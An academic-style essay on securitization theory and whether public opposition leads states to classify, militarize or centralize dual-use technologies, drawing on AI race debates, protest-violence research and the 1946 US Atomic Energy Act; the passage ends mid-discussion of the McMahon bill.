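# When Public Opposition Pushes a Dual-Use Technology into State Security Control

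## Securitization theory and the forms of state security control

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or other harmful uses. Uranium enrichment, for example, produces fuel for power stations and explosive material for bombs, and the techniques that help a laboratory understand a virus may also help it make a more dangerous one. Governments leave most such technologies to companies and universities, under ordinary regulation. They have placed others under state security control, which means keeping the knowledge secret, giving the work to the armed forces, concentrating it in a few bodies under state direction, or some combination of these.

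Some people argue that public opposition can push a government into taking them. Public opposition covers organised objection to a technology, or to the way a state governs it, and ranges from petitions and lawsuits to threats and violence. The argument needs some account of how officials come to see a thing as a matter of security at all. The usual source of one is securitization theory, which scholars associated with Copenhagen began to develop in the late 1980s. (The word comes from banking, where it means turning loans into tradable securities.)

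### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word performs an action, as making a promise or a bet does. Most earlier writers on security had taken threats to be facts about the world and assumed that more security was better. In Wæver's account, a representative of the state who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. A threat to the state's survival comes before everything else because, if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, all its other political questions cease too.

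Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this idea into a general framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They kept survival as the test but applied it across five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). A speaker, the "securitizing actor", claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", such as a nation, humanity or an industry. The speaker addresses this claim to an audience and asks for measures outside normal politics. The claim is a "securitizing move", which becomes securitization if the audience accepts it.

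Britain's entry into the Iraq war illustrates these elements. The speaker was Tony Blair, the prime minister. The threat was the chemical and biological weapons he said Saddam Hussein held, and the chance that terrorists might obtain them. The referent object was Britain, along with other countries Blair thought were at risk. The main audience was the House of Commons, and the exceptional measure was an invasion. The securitizing move succeeded on 18 March 2003, when members of Parliament voted 412 to 149 for the use of force. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. An audience can thus accept a threat whether or not it exists, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, describe the theory as agnostic about whether threats are real.

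According to Balzacq and colleagues, once a community accepts that something threatens it, the authorities may claim money, withhold information, launch military operations or suspend civil liberties. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered securitization successful if people accepted the argument enough for a government to justify emergency measures, whether or not it took any.

Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", and that people in power can always try to gain control of an issue by securitizing it. He compared pressing unwanted change on a ruling elite to playing against an opponent who can rewrite the rules at any moment. His main example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where the regimes tied public order to their own survival. Anyone who wanted change there had to keep the challenge below the level at which the authorities would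 call it a security matter and use that as a pretext to crush it.

### Desecuritization and macrosecuritization

Wæver thought it was often a mistake to seek more security. In his terms, a country has security when it faces a security problem and has an answer to it, and insecurity when it has no answer. It may be better off with no security problem at all. Desecuritization means moving an issue from emergency treatment back to normal politics, where people can bargain over it.

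Wæver's model was the détente of the 1970s and 1980s. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt accepted the existing order in Europe in order to change it later. They also removed some of the threats that Eastern regimes could use to excuse repression. Wæver credited détente with softening those regimes, not with bringing them down. In his account, the language of security itself failed in 1989. Elites lost confidence, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to issue the call to order.

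Wæver also doubted that campaigners should use the language of security, as many environmentalists were doing by the early 1990s in the hope of gaining urgency and resources. He cited the analyst Richard Moss, who warned that security threats invite centralized responses by powerful state organizations. Such responses suit an armed attack but are poorly suited to most environmental problems, and Moss thought the result might even be militarization. Stefan Elbe found a similar trade-off in HIV/AIDS. Security language could raise awareness and money, but it could also shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

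The referent object in most of these cases is a state or a people. Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, pointed out that the theory had focused on this middle level of world politics and neglected what happens above it. Macrosecuritization is their term for securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state. A scientist who warns that nuclear war would end humanity is making a macrosecuritizing move, while a minister who warns that a rival's warheads endanger the nation is making an ordinary securitizing move. Both warnings are about nuclear weapons, but they can call for opposite policies. The political scientist Nathan Sears later used this contrast to explain why great powers so often fail to contain dangers to everyone.

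### Audiences, routines and justification

The audience was the weakest part of the original theory. Its founders said little about who the audience is or how an observer can tell that it has agreed, and Wæver himself has conceded that the term needs a better definition. Thierry Balzacq has helped make audience and context central to the theory. He argues that whether a claim persuades people depends on the setting in which they hear it, their past experience and the speaker's standing with them. He and his co-authors also distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. The scholar Paul Roe argued that Prime Minister Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but obtained from Parliament the formal agreement he needed to act. Balzacq and colleagues call an audience with that power the "enabling audience". For technology, it may be a legislature or a few officials who control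 a budget.

Context can decide whether securitization succeeds, even when the threat is the same. Melissa Curley and Jonathan Herington compared how Vietnam and Indonesia treated avian flu. Vietnam's centralized state delivered the government's warnings to the public with little resistance, and securitization succeeded. In Indonesia, power lay with many local administrations, which repeatedly frustrated the efforts of leaders in Jakarta.

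Didier Bigo turned attention from speeches to everyday practice. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay Bigo co-wrote, locates security in the routine work of police officers, soldiers, customs officials, border guards and intelligence services. These professionals compete for missions, share databases and develop a common sense of what is dangerous. The essay attributes the blurring of police and military roles since the 1970s less to any dramatic change in crime than to struggles among the agencies. Tugba Basaran, who also co-wrote it, has shown that states often use ordinary laws to set up supposedly exceptional arrangements, such as the waiting zones that hold travellers inside airports. If this is right, a technology could pass to security agencies through budget lines and clearance rules, and a historian who looked only for a dramatic speech would miss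 the transfer.

Rita Floyd adapts the form of just war theory to set out when securitization is justified. There must be a real threat to survival, the thing under threat must deserve protection, and those who act must intend to meet that threat, cause no more harm than they prevent, and have a better chance of success than gentler methods would offer. The Commons accepted Blair's claim about Iraq, but it fails the first of these tests. Floyd's later book *The Duty to Secure*, discussed at BISA's *Author meets critics* (2024), a panel at a British international studies conference, is about whether states can have a moral duty to securitize, not just permission. Critics reply that she brings back the objective threats that securitization theory had set aside. But anyone who wants to judge a policy, rather than only describe how it came about, probably has to bring them back.

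### Framing and causes

The main objection to securitization theory is that it explains how people frame an issue better than it explains why anything happens. McDonald's *Securitization and the Construction of Security* finds the framework too narrow because it focuses mainly on the speech of dominant actors, the moment when they intervene, and the naming of threats. It therefore doesn't explain why some claims gain acceptance and others fail, or how certain people came to have the authority to make them. Scholars have also studied successes far more than failures, which may exaggerate the power of speech. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI policy, adds that the theory offers little explanation of how an accepted threat turns into working rules.

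Researchers disagree about what counts as a case of securitization. Stritzel (2007) complained of contradictory applications of the theory, and migration in Europe is an example. Most scholars who have studied it conclude that the European Union securitized asylum and migration. But Christina Boswell found very few attempts in European public debate to link migration with terrorism in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Where policy did link them, officials mostly used migration controls to look for terrorists and seldom used counter-terrorism methods on migrants. Boswell and the other scholars disagree largely because they give different weight to practices and public argument.

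Stefano Guzzini offers the best-known reply in *Securitization as a causal mechanism* (2011). He argues that researchers who use the theory already rely on causes and should admit it. He treats securitization as a causal mechanism, a process that can carry events from one point to another in the right circumstances, but not everywhere. *Re-interpreting the Copenhagen School of Security Studies*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, places such a mechanism between a general law and a mere description. Guzzini's reply preserves the theory as an explanation, but because the mechanism works only sometimes, a historian must show in each case that officials heard the claim, accepted it and acted on it, and must consider whether they would have acted anyway.

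### Classification, militarization and centralization

The phrase "exceptional measures" is too loose to settle such questions. For technology, three more definite things to look for are classification, militarization and centralization. Classification uses legal secrecy to limit information to people the state has cleared. Militarization shifts a technology's purpose, funding or control to armed forces or intelligence agencies. Centralization concentrates development or decisions in the state, or in a few bodies it directs.

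Wartime weapons projects have often combined all three forms of control, but the three do not always occur together. After the eradication of smallpox, the World Health Organization had the known stocks of the virus confined to two state laboratories, one American and one Russian. This made the research about as centralized as it could be, yet scientists have published the virus's genome for anyone to read. In 2001 the US Department of Energy made secret a laser method of enriching uranium, which a private Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed to make reactor fuel. The company and the project stayed in private hands, and the purpose stayed commercial. The US military runs the satellite navigation system GPS centrally and reserves some encrypted signals for itself, but the government publishes the specifications of the civilian signals, and any manufacturer may build a receiver.

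Ordinary safety regulation, however strict, is not a form of state security control. A medicines regulator can permanently keep a drug off the market, but it does so under published rules, and the manufacturer keeps its laboratory and can challenge the decision in court. Public ownership is not in itself a sign of security control either. When Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947, it put the whole industry under one board, mainly to improve investment, output and the miners' conditions. Centralization counts as security control when officials justify it by citing a threat to survival or to the nation's defence. The distinction can be hard to draw because governments often have both security and other reasons, and do not always state the real one.

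### Technical and public oversight

Each form of control also changes who can check the work. Technical oversight is inspection by people who can find faults in a system and get them corrected. When engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration find a dangerous defect in a type of aircraft, for instance, the agency can order owners to repair it. Public oversight is accountability to legislatures, courts, the press and citizens. For example, the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, investigated abuses by the CIA, the FBI and other agencies and published much of what it found.

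A state can have technical oversight without public oversight, or the reverse. A secret laboratory may employ excellent inspectors whose reports voters never see, and a legislature may hold open hearings on a technology that none of its members understands. Classification directly reduces public oversight because journalists and most citizens have no clearance. Its effect on technical oversight depends on whom the state clears and whether those people can force others to fix the problems they find.

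## Two ways opposition could lead to security control, and how to test them

Public opposition could bring a technology under state security control by two routes. In the first, officials accept the critics' claim that the technology is dangerous and respond by guarding it or building it for the nation. A scientist's warning about a new weapon might have this effect. In the second, officials see the critics as the danger and protect the technology from them, as they might after an arson attack on a laboratory. The two routes need separate tests because they depend on officials believing different things.

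### Officials who believe the critics

The argument for the first route has five premises:

1. Critics warn that a technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. Officials hear the warning and come to believe that the technology is powerful.
3. Officials see the danger mainly as a danger to their own nation, because a rival might get the technology first.
4. They therefore classify the technology, militarize it or centralize it. They do not ban it, regulate it openly or share control of it with other countries.
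5. Without the critics, they would have done this later, less fully or not at all.

Critics who warn of catastrophe usually want restraint, so it is surprising when officials turn a danger to humanity into a danger to the nation. Nathan Sears gave the fullest explanation of that step in his 2023 doctoral thesis. Its abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, starts from the fact that no world body has the authority and the means to act for humanity. The great powers therefore decide what happens, and two views of the danger, as a threat to humanity and as a threat to the nation, compete for their leaders' attention. When the national view wins, leaders fear the other side more than the common threat, and macrosecuritization fails.

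Sears traced the outcome to three conditions: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence various domestic groups have over the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. His main cases were the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), posted online under the name Deogin, draws on the thesis. Futerman lists ten threats that Sears examined and counts four of them as at least partial successes for appeals to humanity: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

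Sears's thesis also leaves part of the first route untested. It explains why states fail to remove a danger, but a state can fail in that way without taking control of any technology. Biodiversity loss is on his list, for example, and no government responded to it by making ecological research secret. The thesis also does not show that critics cause the national response. They may simply lose an argument to generals and ministers who would have acted the same way anyway. Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response by states, so it is true by definition that failures leave a danger in place. The evidence therefore has to come from his histories of how the national account prevailed.

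Security control may be most likely when leaders only half believe a warning. A leader who is convinced that a weapon is powerful, but not that it will end civilization, has a reason to want it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, examines why states adopted the atomic bomb and then kept it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary for a general audience, describes President Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb threatened all humanity, and Stalin as seeming never to have considered the idea. By the time people widely recognised the danger, institutions had grown up around the bomb that made it hard to give up.

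Futerman himself was criticising *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in a secret programme he called "the Project". Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the series and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to AI endangering the human species, while three described a race with China. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to foresee, because officials who came to believe that survival depended on AI supremacy would start racing whether or not they had a real competitor.

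Aschenbrenner suggested that a healthy American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Futerman replied that the sense of national emergency needed to build the lead would make it hard to slow down afterwards. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project carried on after the German atomic bomb effort had failed.

One reader, Stephen Clare, objected that Futerman treated the matter as a choice between narratives and ignored incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty on AI safety would be unstable because each side would fear the other might break out and gain a decisive advantage. Futerman admitted he had missed this passage but thought the claim needed a much better defence.

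If Clare is right, governments will seek control of a decisive technology whatever its critics say, so opposition adds little to the first route. If Futerman is right, the way people describe a danger can change what governments do about it. Aschenbrenner's essays show how someone can turn a warning about a technology's power into a case for a national programme, but they are not an example of protest producing one, because he wanted the United States to build superintelligence.

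Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the failures differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers working within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, that is, to treat them as permanent. If this is right, a warning may produce neither restraint nor a crash programme, because officials come to see the danger as something to live with.

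### Officials who see the critics as the danger

The second route also has five premises:

1. Some opponents threaten or attack people or property connected with a technology.
2. Officials describe this as a threat to something that must survive, such as an industry or the nation's technical lead. They may blame peaceful critics as well.
3. The audience whose consent officials need accepts harsher measures.
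4. The measures go beyond policing the attackers and change who controls the technology or who may know about it.
5. Officials would not have taken these measures anyway.

Climate politics shows that speakers can redirect a claim of danger in this way. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) describes how some speakers present climate policy, rather than climate change, as an existential threat to ways of life that depend on fossil fuels, and use that threat to justify extraordinary measures.

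The most direct statement of the second route for AI is *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. It argues that violence against AI developers would increase the risk of human extinction. It predicts that an attack would turn AI safety from a policy debate into a security threat, and that decisions could move to "classified settings dominated by defense agencies". Companies would probably cite security as a reason to classify research, cancel external audits and remove whistleblower protections. Leaders who feared for their lives would speed up development, hoping to reach safety through technical superiority. The crisis would also favour leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and quick decisions over more cautious ones.

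The post offers these as predictions and gives no historical cases. Commenters raised several objections. One asked why attackers would target researchers rather than infrastructure. The target could affect the outcome because a government can guard a building without classifying the work inside. The same commenter pointed out that small independent groups often have advantages over large states. But this does little to weaken the prediction about secrecy, because a government that cannot catch its attackers may have more reason to hide information from them.

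The commenter also doubted that violence would discredit the whole movement, because any violent group would probably be a separate faction. Radical environmentalists are one, and they do not seem to have had much effect on mainstream climate activism. Another reader complained that supporters of violence were unlikely to come forward and correct mistakes in the argument. The author accepted this, but had decided not to make the best case for violence because people might quote it out of context.

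### Does violence make audiences accept harsher measures?

Researchers have tested parts of the second route, though not on technology. The most detailed study, Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), compared the effects of nonviolent and violent protests led by black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Wasow counted a county as exposed if a protest of at least modest size took place within 100 miles during the two years before a presidential election, and he followed the same counties across the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and the model.

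Places with violent protests might have been moving towards the Republicans for other reasons, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the protests. In April 1968, 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets, but April rain has no obvious way of changing a November vote except through its effect on protest. Using rainfall is therefore somewhat like assigning violence to places at random. With this method, Wasow estimated that the Democrats lost 5.6 to 7.9 points because of the violence in counties that were at least 90 per cent white. Simpler comparisons gave a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Rainfall before the assassination, or later in April when few protests took place, had no detectable relation to the vote.

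Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming the violence had cost the Democrats about two points in the affected counties. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75 per cent of the simulations.

Newspaper coverage may explain part of the effect. When police attacked peaceful marchers, reporters kept writing about rights. When protesters used violence, coverage turned to riots and disorder, even if the police had shown restraint. In an August 1968 poll, 81 per cent of respondents agreed that law and order had broken down. Nixon campaigned on that issue, so a vote for him is at least indirect evidence that people would accept harsher measures.

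But Wasow studied an unusual period, with more than 750 violent protests, and said that fewer might have a different effect or none. White voters were also reacting to black protesters in a deeply divided country. Ryan Enos, a political scientist who has studied a later riot, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the destruction and racial tension of the 1960s make comparisons with recent unrest difficult. A few attacks on laboratories or companies would be even less comparable.

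In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in all according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants read about protesters for causes such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Some of the protesters behaved moderately, while others blocked highways or vandalized property. Participants supported movements less when protesters used the more extreme actions. Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research, *Activist's Dilemma*, attributes the effect to moral disapproval, which makes people less likely to identify with the protesters. Even people who shared the protesters' politics reacted this way.

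The researchers also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and the activists tended to believe such tactics would win people over. But these experiments measured support for movements, and a person can dislike a group of protesters without wanting the state to take control of what the group opposes.

The damage does not always spread to peaceful critics, either. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics but kept the description of the second, peaceful group the same. In its radical form, the first animal rights group doused delivery trucks with animal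 blood and sometimes advocated violence, while the first climate group damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the peaceful one in both experiments. The average score rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained. Radical aims without radical tactics had little effect. The peaceful group apparently looked more reasonable by comparison. Support for the wider cause did not fall.

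This favours the LessWrong commenter who expected the public to distinguish between factions. But participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues note that a movement's opponents might try to do this, which could weaken or even reverse the effect. Officials would have a reason to do so if they wanted to blame peaceful critics for an attack.

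People can also judge a cause separately from its supporters. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes more recent experiments in which extreme protest lowered support for the activist group. In the more detailed experiment, it also increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it. For a technology, such a result would fit the first route better than the second, because the audience would worry more about the danger but think less of the people who warned of it.

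Voters sometimes respond to violence with concessions. On 29 April 1992, a jury acquitted four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. The riot that followed killed 54 people and caused more than a billion dollars of damage. Californians voted on education spending about a month later, as they had in June 1990. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared the change in support for state schools, which many voters associated with black and other minority children, with the change in support for universities, which had no such association. Around Los Angeles, support for school spending rose.

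*Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that the increase was greatest near the riot and did not appear in the rest of California. Unprecedented numbers of people in Los Angeles registered to vote afterwards, most of them as Democrats, so the riot seems to have worked largely by bringing new voters to the polls. In national surveys after the riot, 51 per cent of Americans wanted more emphasis on social services and 37 per cent wanted more on law and order.

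The results from 1968 and 1992 can both be right. Wasow measured votes for president across much of the country, while Enos and his co-authors measured votes near the violence on a particular policy. *How urban riots influence political behavior*, a study of the 2011 London riots, points out that people can change their views on an issue without changing their choice of candidate. How people interpreted the violence probably mattered too, since many Americans in 1992 saw a grievance behind the riot that they thought the government should address.

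*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) provides a broader check, combining about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with greater hostility to outsiders, more conservative views and more support for national leaders, but the average effects were small and varied widely. They were larger in studies of Islamist violence and in studies from the United States or Israel. In *How terrorism affects our attitudes* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2022), Godefroidt said there was too little research on other kinds of terrorism, which would include most violence by opponents of a technology.

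Violence can therefore make an audience more willing to accept harsh measures, but not reliably. The effect appears to depend on how much violence there is, whether people see a legitimate grievance behind it, and whether they connect it with a group they already fear.

### From voters to officials

Security control seldom depends directly on voters. A president can classify information without a public vote, and a defence ministry can fund a laboratory from a budget that few citizens read. The legislators or officials who make up the enabling audience know things the public does not and have their own institutions to defend, and an attack may also frighten them personally.

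Wasow found that from 1964 to 1967, members of Congress talked more about riots after outbreaks of violent protest. In early 1968 an anti-riot proposal from President Johnson failed to gain support, but in the week after King's assassination Congress passed a civil rights act that included an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives. Wasow also found that violent protest helped to predict newspaper headlines and congressional speeches about riots a day later. It did not predict public concern in the monthly polls, although monthly data may be too coarse to show the connection. Politicians may therefore respond to violence without waiting for the public to demand it.

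Politicians may also have wanted the measures already. Wasow cites the political scientist Vesla Weaver, whose work on the same period found that unrest had little effect on repression apart from how elites used it strategically. If so, violence gave politicians an opportunity to adopt the measures more than a reason to want them. The same could be true of a defence agency that had long wanted authority over a technology.

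Studies disagree about how widely governments curtail rights after terrorist attacks. Hunter's *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (2016) examined 48 democracies from 1971 to 2007 and found that domestic and international attacks weakened both civil liberties and political rights, though more in some types of democracy than in others. A study summarised by PoliSciData looked only at cross-border attacks. Repeated attacks were associated with more killings and disappearances by governments, but had no discernible effect on torture, political imprisonment, or freedom of speech, assembly and religion. The findings may differ partly because the two studies counted different kinds of attack. Neither study supports a simple rule that attacks reduce every freedom.

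All this research is about how states treat people, and none of it measures whether a government classified a technology, gave it to the armed forces or centralized its development after an attack. A state can jail an arsonist and ban a protest camp without changing how it controls the technology. The claim that measures against critics spread to the technology itself therefore depends on historical cases.

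### Five questions for each case

A historian can use the same five questions to compare very different technologies:

1. What did people oppose, and how? Opponents may object to a technology, to a particular use of it or to the state's control over it, and a lawsuit puts different pressure on officials from a bomb threat.
2. What control already existed? If the armed forces ran a programme before anyone protested, the protest cannot explain why they ran it, though it might explain a later change.
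3. What changed, and when? The answer should name a definite act of classification, militarization or centralization, or a move in the other direction. A speech about danger is not enough.
4. What reasons did officials record? Minutes and letters written before a decision are better evidence than speeches and memoirs that came after it.
5. What rival cause would explain the change? War, espionage, competition between states and the arrival of a new capability can all lead to security control without any opposition.

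The reasons officials recorded help show which route they followed. If they followed the first, their papers should show that they took the critics' warning seriously and drew a conclusion from it about what their own country should do. If they followed the second, the papers should mention threats, sabotage or protesters. Papers that discuss only a foreign rival are evidence against both routes. However, officials may use an attack as a public excuse for a decision they had already made. Governments also tend to keep papers on secret programmes closed for decades, so judgments about recent cases depend more on what officials chose to say in public.

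Comparing countries can help separate the effect of opposition from other causes. If several countries took control of the same technology at about the same time, and only one of them had a protest movement, the protest is unlikely to be the main reason. If control tightened only in the country with the movement, the evidence that opposition contributed is stronger. Timing can also help, especially if records show when drafting began. A rule issued two weeks after an attack may look like a response to it, but officials may have been drafting the rule for two years.

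### Why technologies without opposition count

Counting how many technologies ended up under security control can mislead if the count includes only those that people protested against. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 dual-use technologies and 20 of them meet serious public opposition. The state takes control of 13 of those 20, or 65 per cent. Anyone who looked only at these 20 might conclude that opposition usually leads to security control.

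The other 80 technologies meet no serious opposition, and the state takes control of 28 of them, or 35 per cent. Opposition still seems to matter, since the rate is almost twice as high with it as without it. But suppose that 35 of the 100 technologies have great military value, and that people are more likely to protest against those. The invented figures then divide as follows:

| Invented example | With public opposition | Without public opposition |
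|---|---|---|
| Great military value | 12 of 15 controlled (80%) | 16 of 20 controlled (80%) |
| Little military value | 1 of 5 controlled (20%) | 12 of 60 controlled (20%) |
| All technologies | 13 of 20 controlled (65%) | 28 of 80 controlled (35%) |

With these invented numbers, opposition makes no difference to state control among technologies of similar military value. Military value attracts both protesters and the state, so the protesters appear to have brought the state in. Other invented numbers could hide a real effect, or show that opposition made control less likely.

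Nobody has a real table of this kind. Historians tend to write about dramatic cases, and few people study technologies that aroused some protest and then stayed in civilian hands. Research on radical protest has a similar weakness. Simpson and colleagues quote Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, who warned that such work tends to reflect "biases of case selection and context". With only a few well-documented technologies to compare, a percentage would mean little, so we have to rely mostly on the dates and documents in each case. A case in which protest was followed by looser control is as informative as one in which it was followed by secrecy.

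## Atomic scientists' warnings and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The atomic bomb is the best-known test of the first route, in which officials accept a warning about a technology and respond by taking national control of it. In the autumn of 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb began to warn Congress and the public that it could destroy civilization. In August 1946, President Truman signed a law that made atomic energy a state monopoly and nearly all information about it secret. But the army had run the bomb programme for three years before the public knew of it, and the scientists were asking for less secrecy and less military control, so the case seems to fit the route less well than the order of events suggests.

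### Secrecy before the protest

American physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before their government asked them to. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Szilard urged colleagues from February 1939 to withhold their results. The results they withheld included the finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. By June 1940, a committee of American physicists was reviewing papers on fission before journals could publish them.

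Szilard also helped write the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October and ordered faster work two years later. This is probably the clearest case in nuclear history of a warning that led to a national programme, but it wasn't opposition. Szilard and Einstein wanted the United States to act, and their warning was already about a rival.

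Civilians also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that people may know only what their own task requires. A committee of science administrators under Vannevar Bush adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The army took over the work, which became known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942, and General Leslie Groves enforced the rule far more strictly. Only about twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. By August 1945 the United States had classified, militarized and centralized the technology, and most Americans did not know it existed.

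The government loosened its secrecy a little. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, a general account of the science and organisation behind the bomb. In November, when Groves realised that Congress would not legislate soon, he asked senior scientists on the project to write rules for releasing more information.

### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

The War Department had drafted a peacetime law on atomic energy before the war ended. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, its drafters wanted to ensure maximum security and military control long after the war. Their May–Johnson bill would have given sweeping powers to a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. Groves, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, testified for it.

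The scientists were divided over the bill. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it half-heartedly but insisted that total control should not be the pattern for the future, as Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reported. Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi also found it acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, while many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected. The objectors wrote to Congress, spoke to reporters and formed local associations, which joined to form the Federation of American Scientists. Some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*, but the campaign was otherwise conventional lobbying.

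Most of the scientists objected to how the state planned to govern atomic energy, and above all to continued military control of research. They sometimes appealed to the national interest rather than to humanity. Fermi, for example, warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free.

In *Liminal 1946*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes the dissatisfied scientists as a formidable lobby. They found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. By the end of 1945, the May–Johnson bill had lost the support of both Congress and Truman.

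### "One World or None" and international control

The scientists also wanted to put the bomb under international control. They argued that other countries would soon be able to build it, that there was no defence against it, and that only an international authority could prevent an arms race. In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a short book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York. The contributors used fear deliberately, hoping it would lead readers to support an agreement between nations.

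Officials took up much of the idea. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department received the same month, drew heavily on Oppenheimer's advice. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control the world's uranium and inspect every plant using significant amounts of it. Countries could use atomic energy peacefully but not make weapons. Wellerstein points out that the plan relied on physical control of materials rather than secrecy. Truman and his more hawkish advisers disliked it, but after it leaked and the State Department published it, people understood it to be the American position.

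Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, countries would agree in advance on penalties for violations, and no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would keep its few bombs until it was sure that the Soviet Union was not building any. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that the United States disarm first and that each country police itself. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to study their effects on ships. By September Baruch had told Truman that no agreement was in sight.

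Oppenheimer thought Baruch's changes had wrecked the plan. Wellerstein judges Baruch less harshly, because later experience with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has shown that inspection and violations are the hard part of any such agreement. He also doubts that better terms would have persuaded Stalin, since genuine inspection would have forced the Soviet Union to become much more open. Stalin would not promise to disarm while the Americans were still building bombs. This is the failure of macrosecuritization that Nathan Sears described.

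### The McMahon bill and the Canadian spy ring

McMahon introduced his own bill, which the scientists had helped him shape, on 20 December 1945. It called for basic scientific information to be shared freely and related technical information to be shared as liberally as possible. The drafters tried to separate the two by treating results as basic science and the methods of achieving them as technical information. Presumably, a measured property of plutonium would count as basic science and a process for separating plutonium from uranium as technical information. The new civilian commission could restrict technical information only within the meaning of the existing Espionage Act.

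McMahon was as strict as the army about materials. His bill banned private ownership of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that made it. The bill the scientists favoured therefore included a state monopoly from the start. The monopoly also matched their international plan, which would have given similar powers to a world authority.

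Groves opposed the bill because of its weak security provisions and the small role it left for the armed forces. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, objected more specifically, telling McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not clearly prohibit people from passing on military information by word of mouth unless they had subversive intent, and that it did not cover information private persons discovered themselves.

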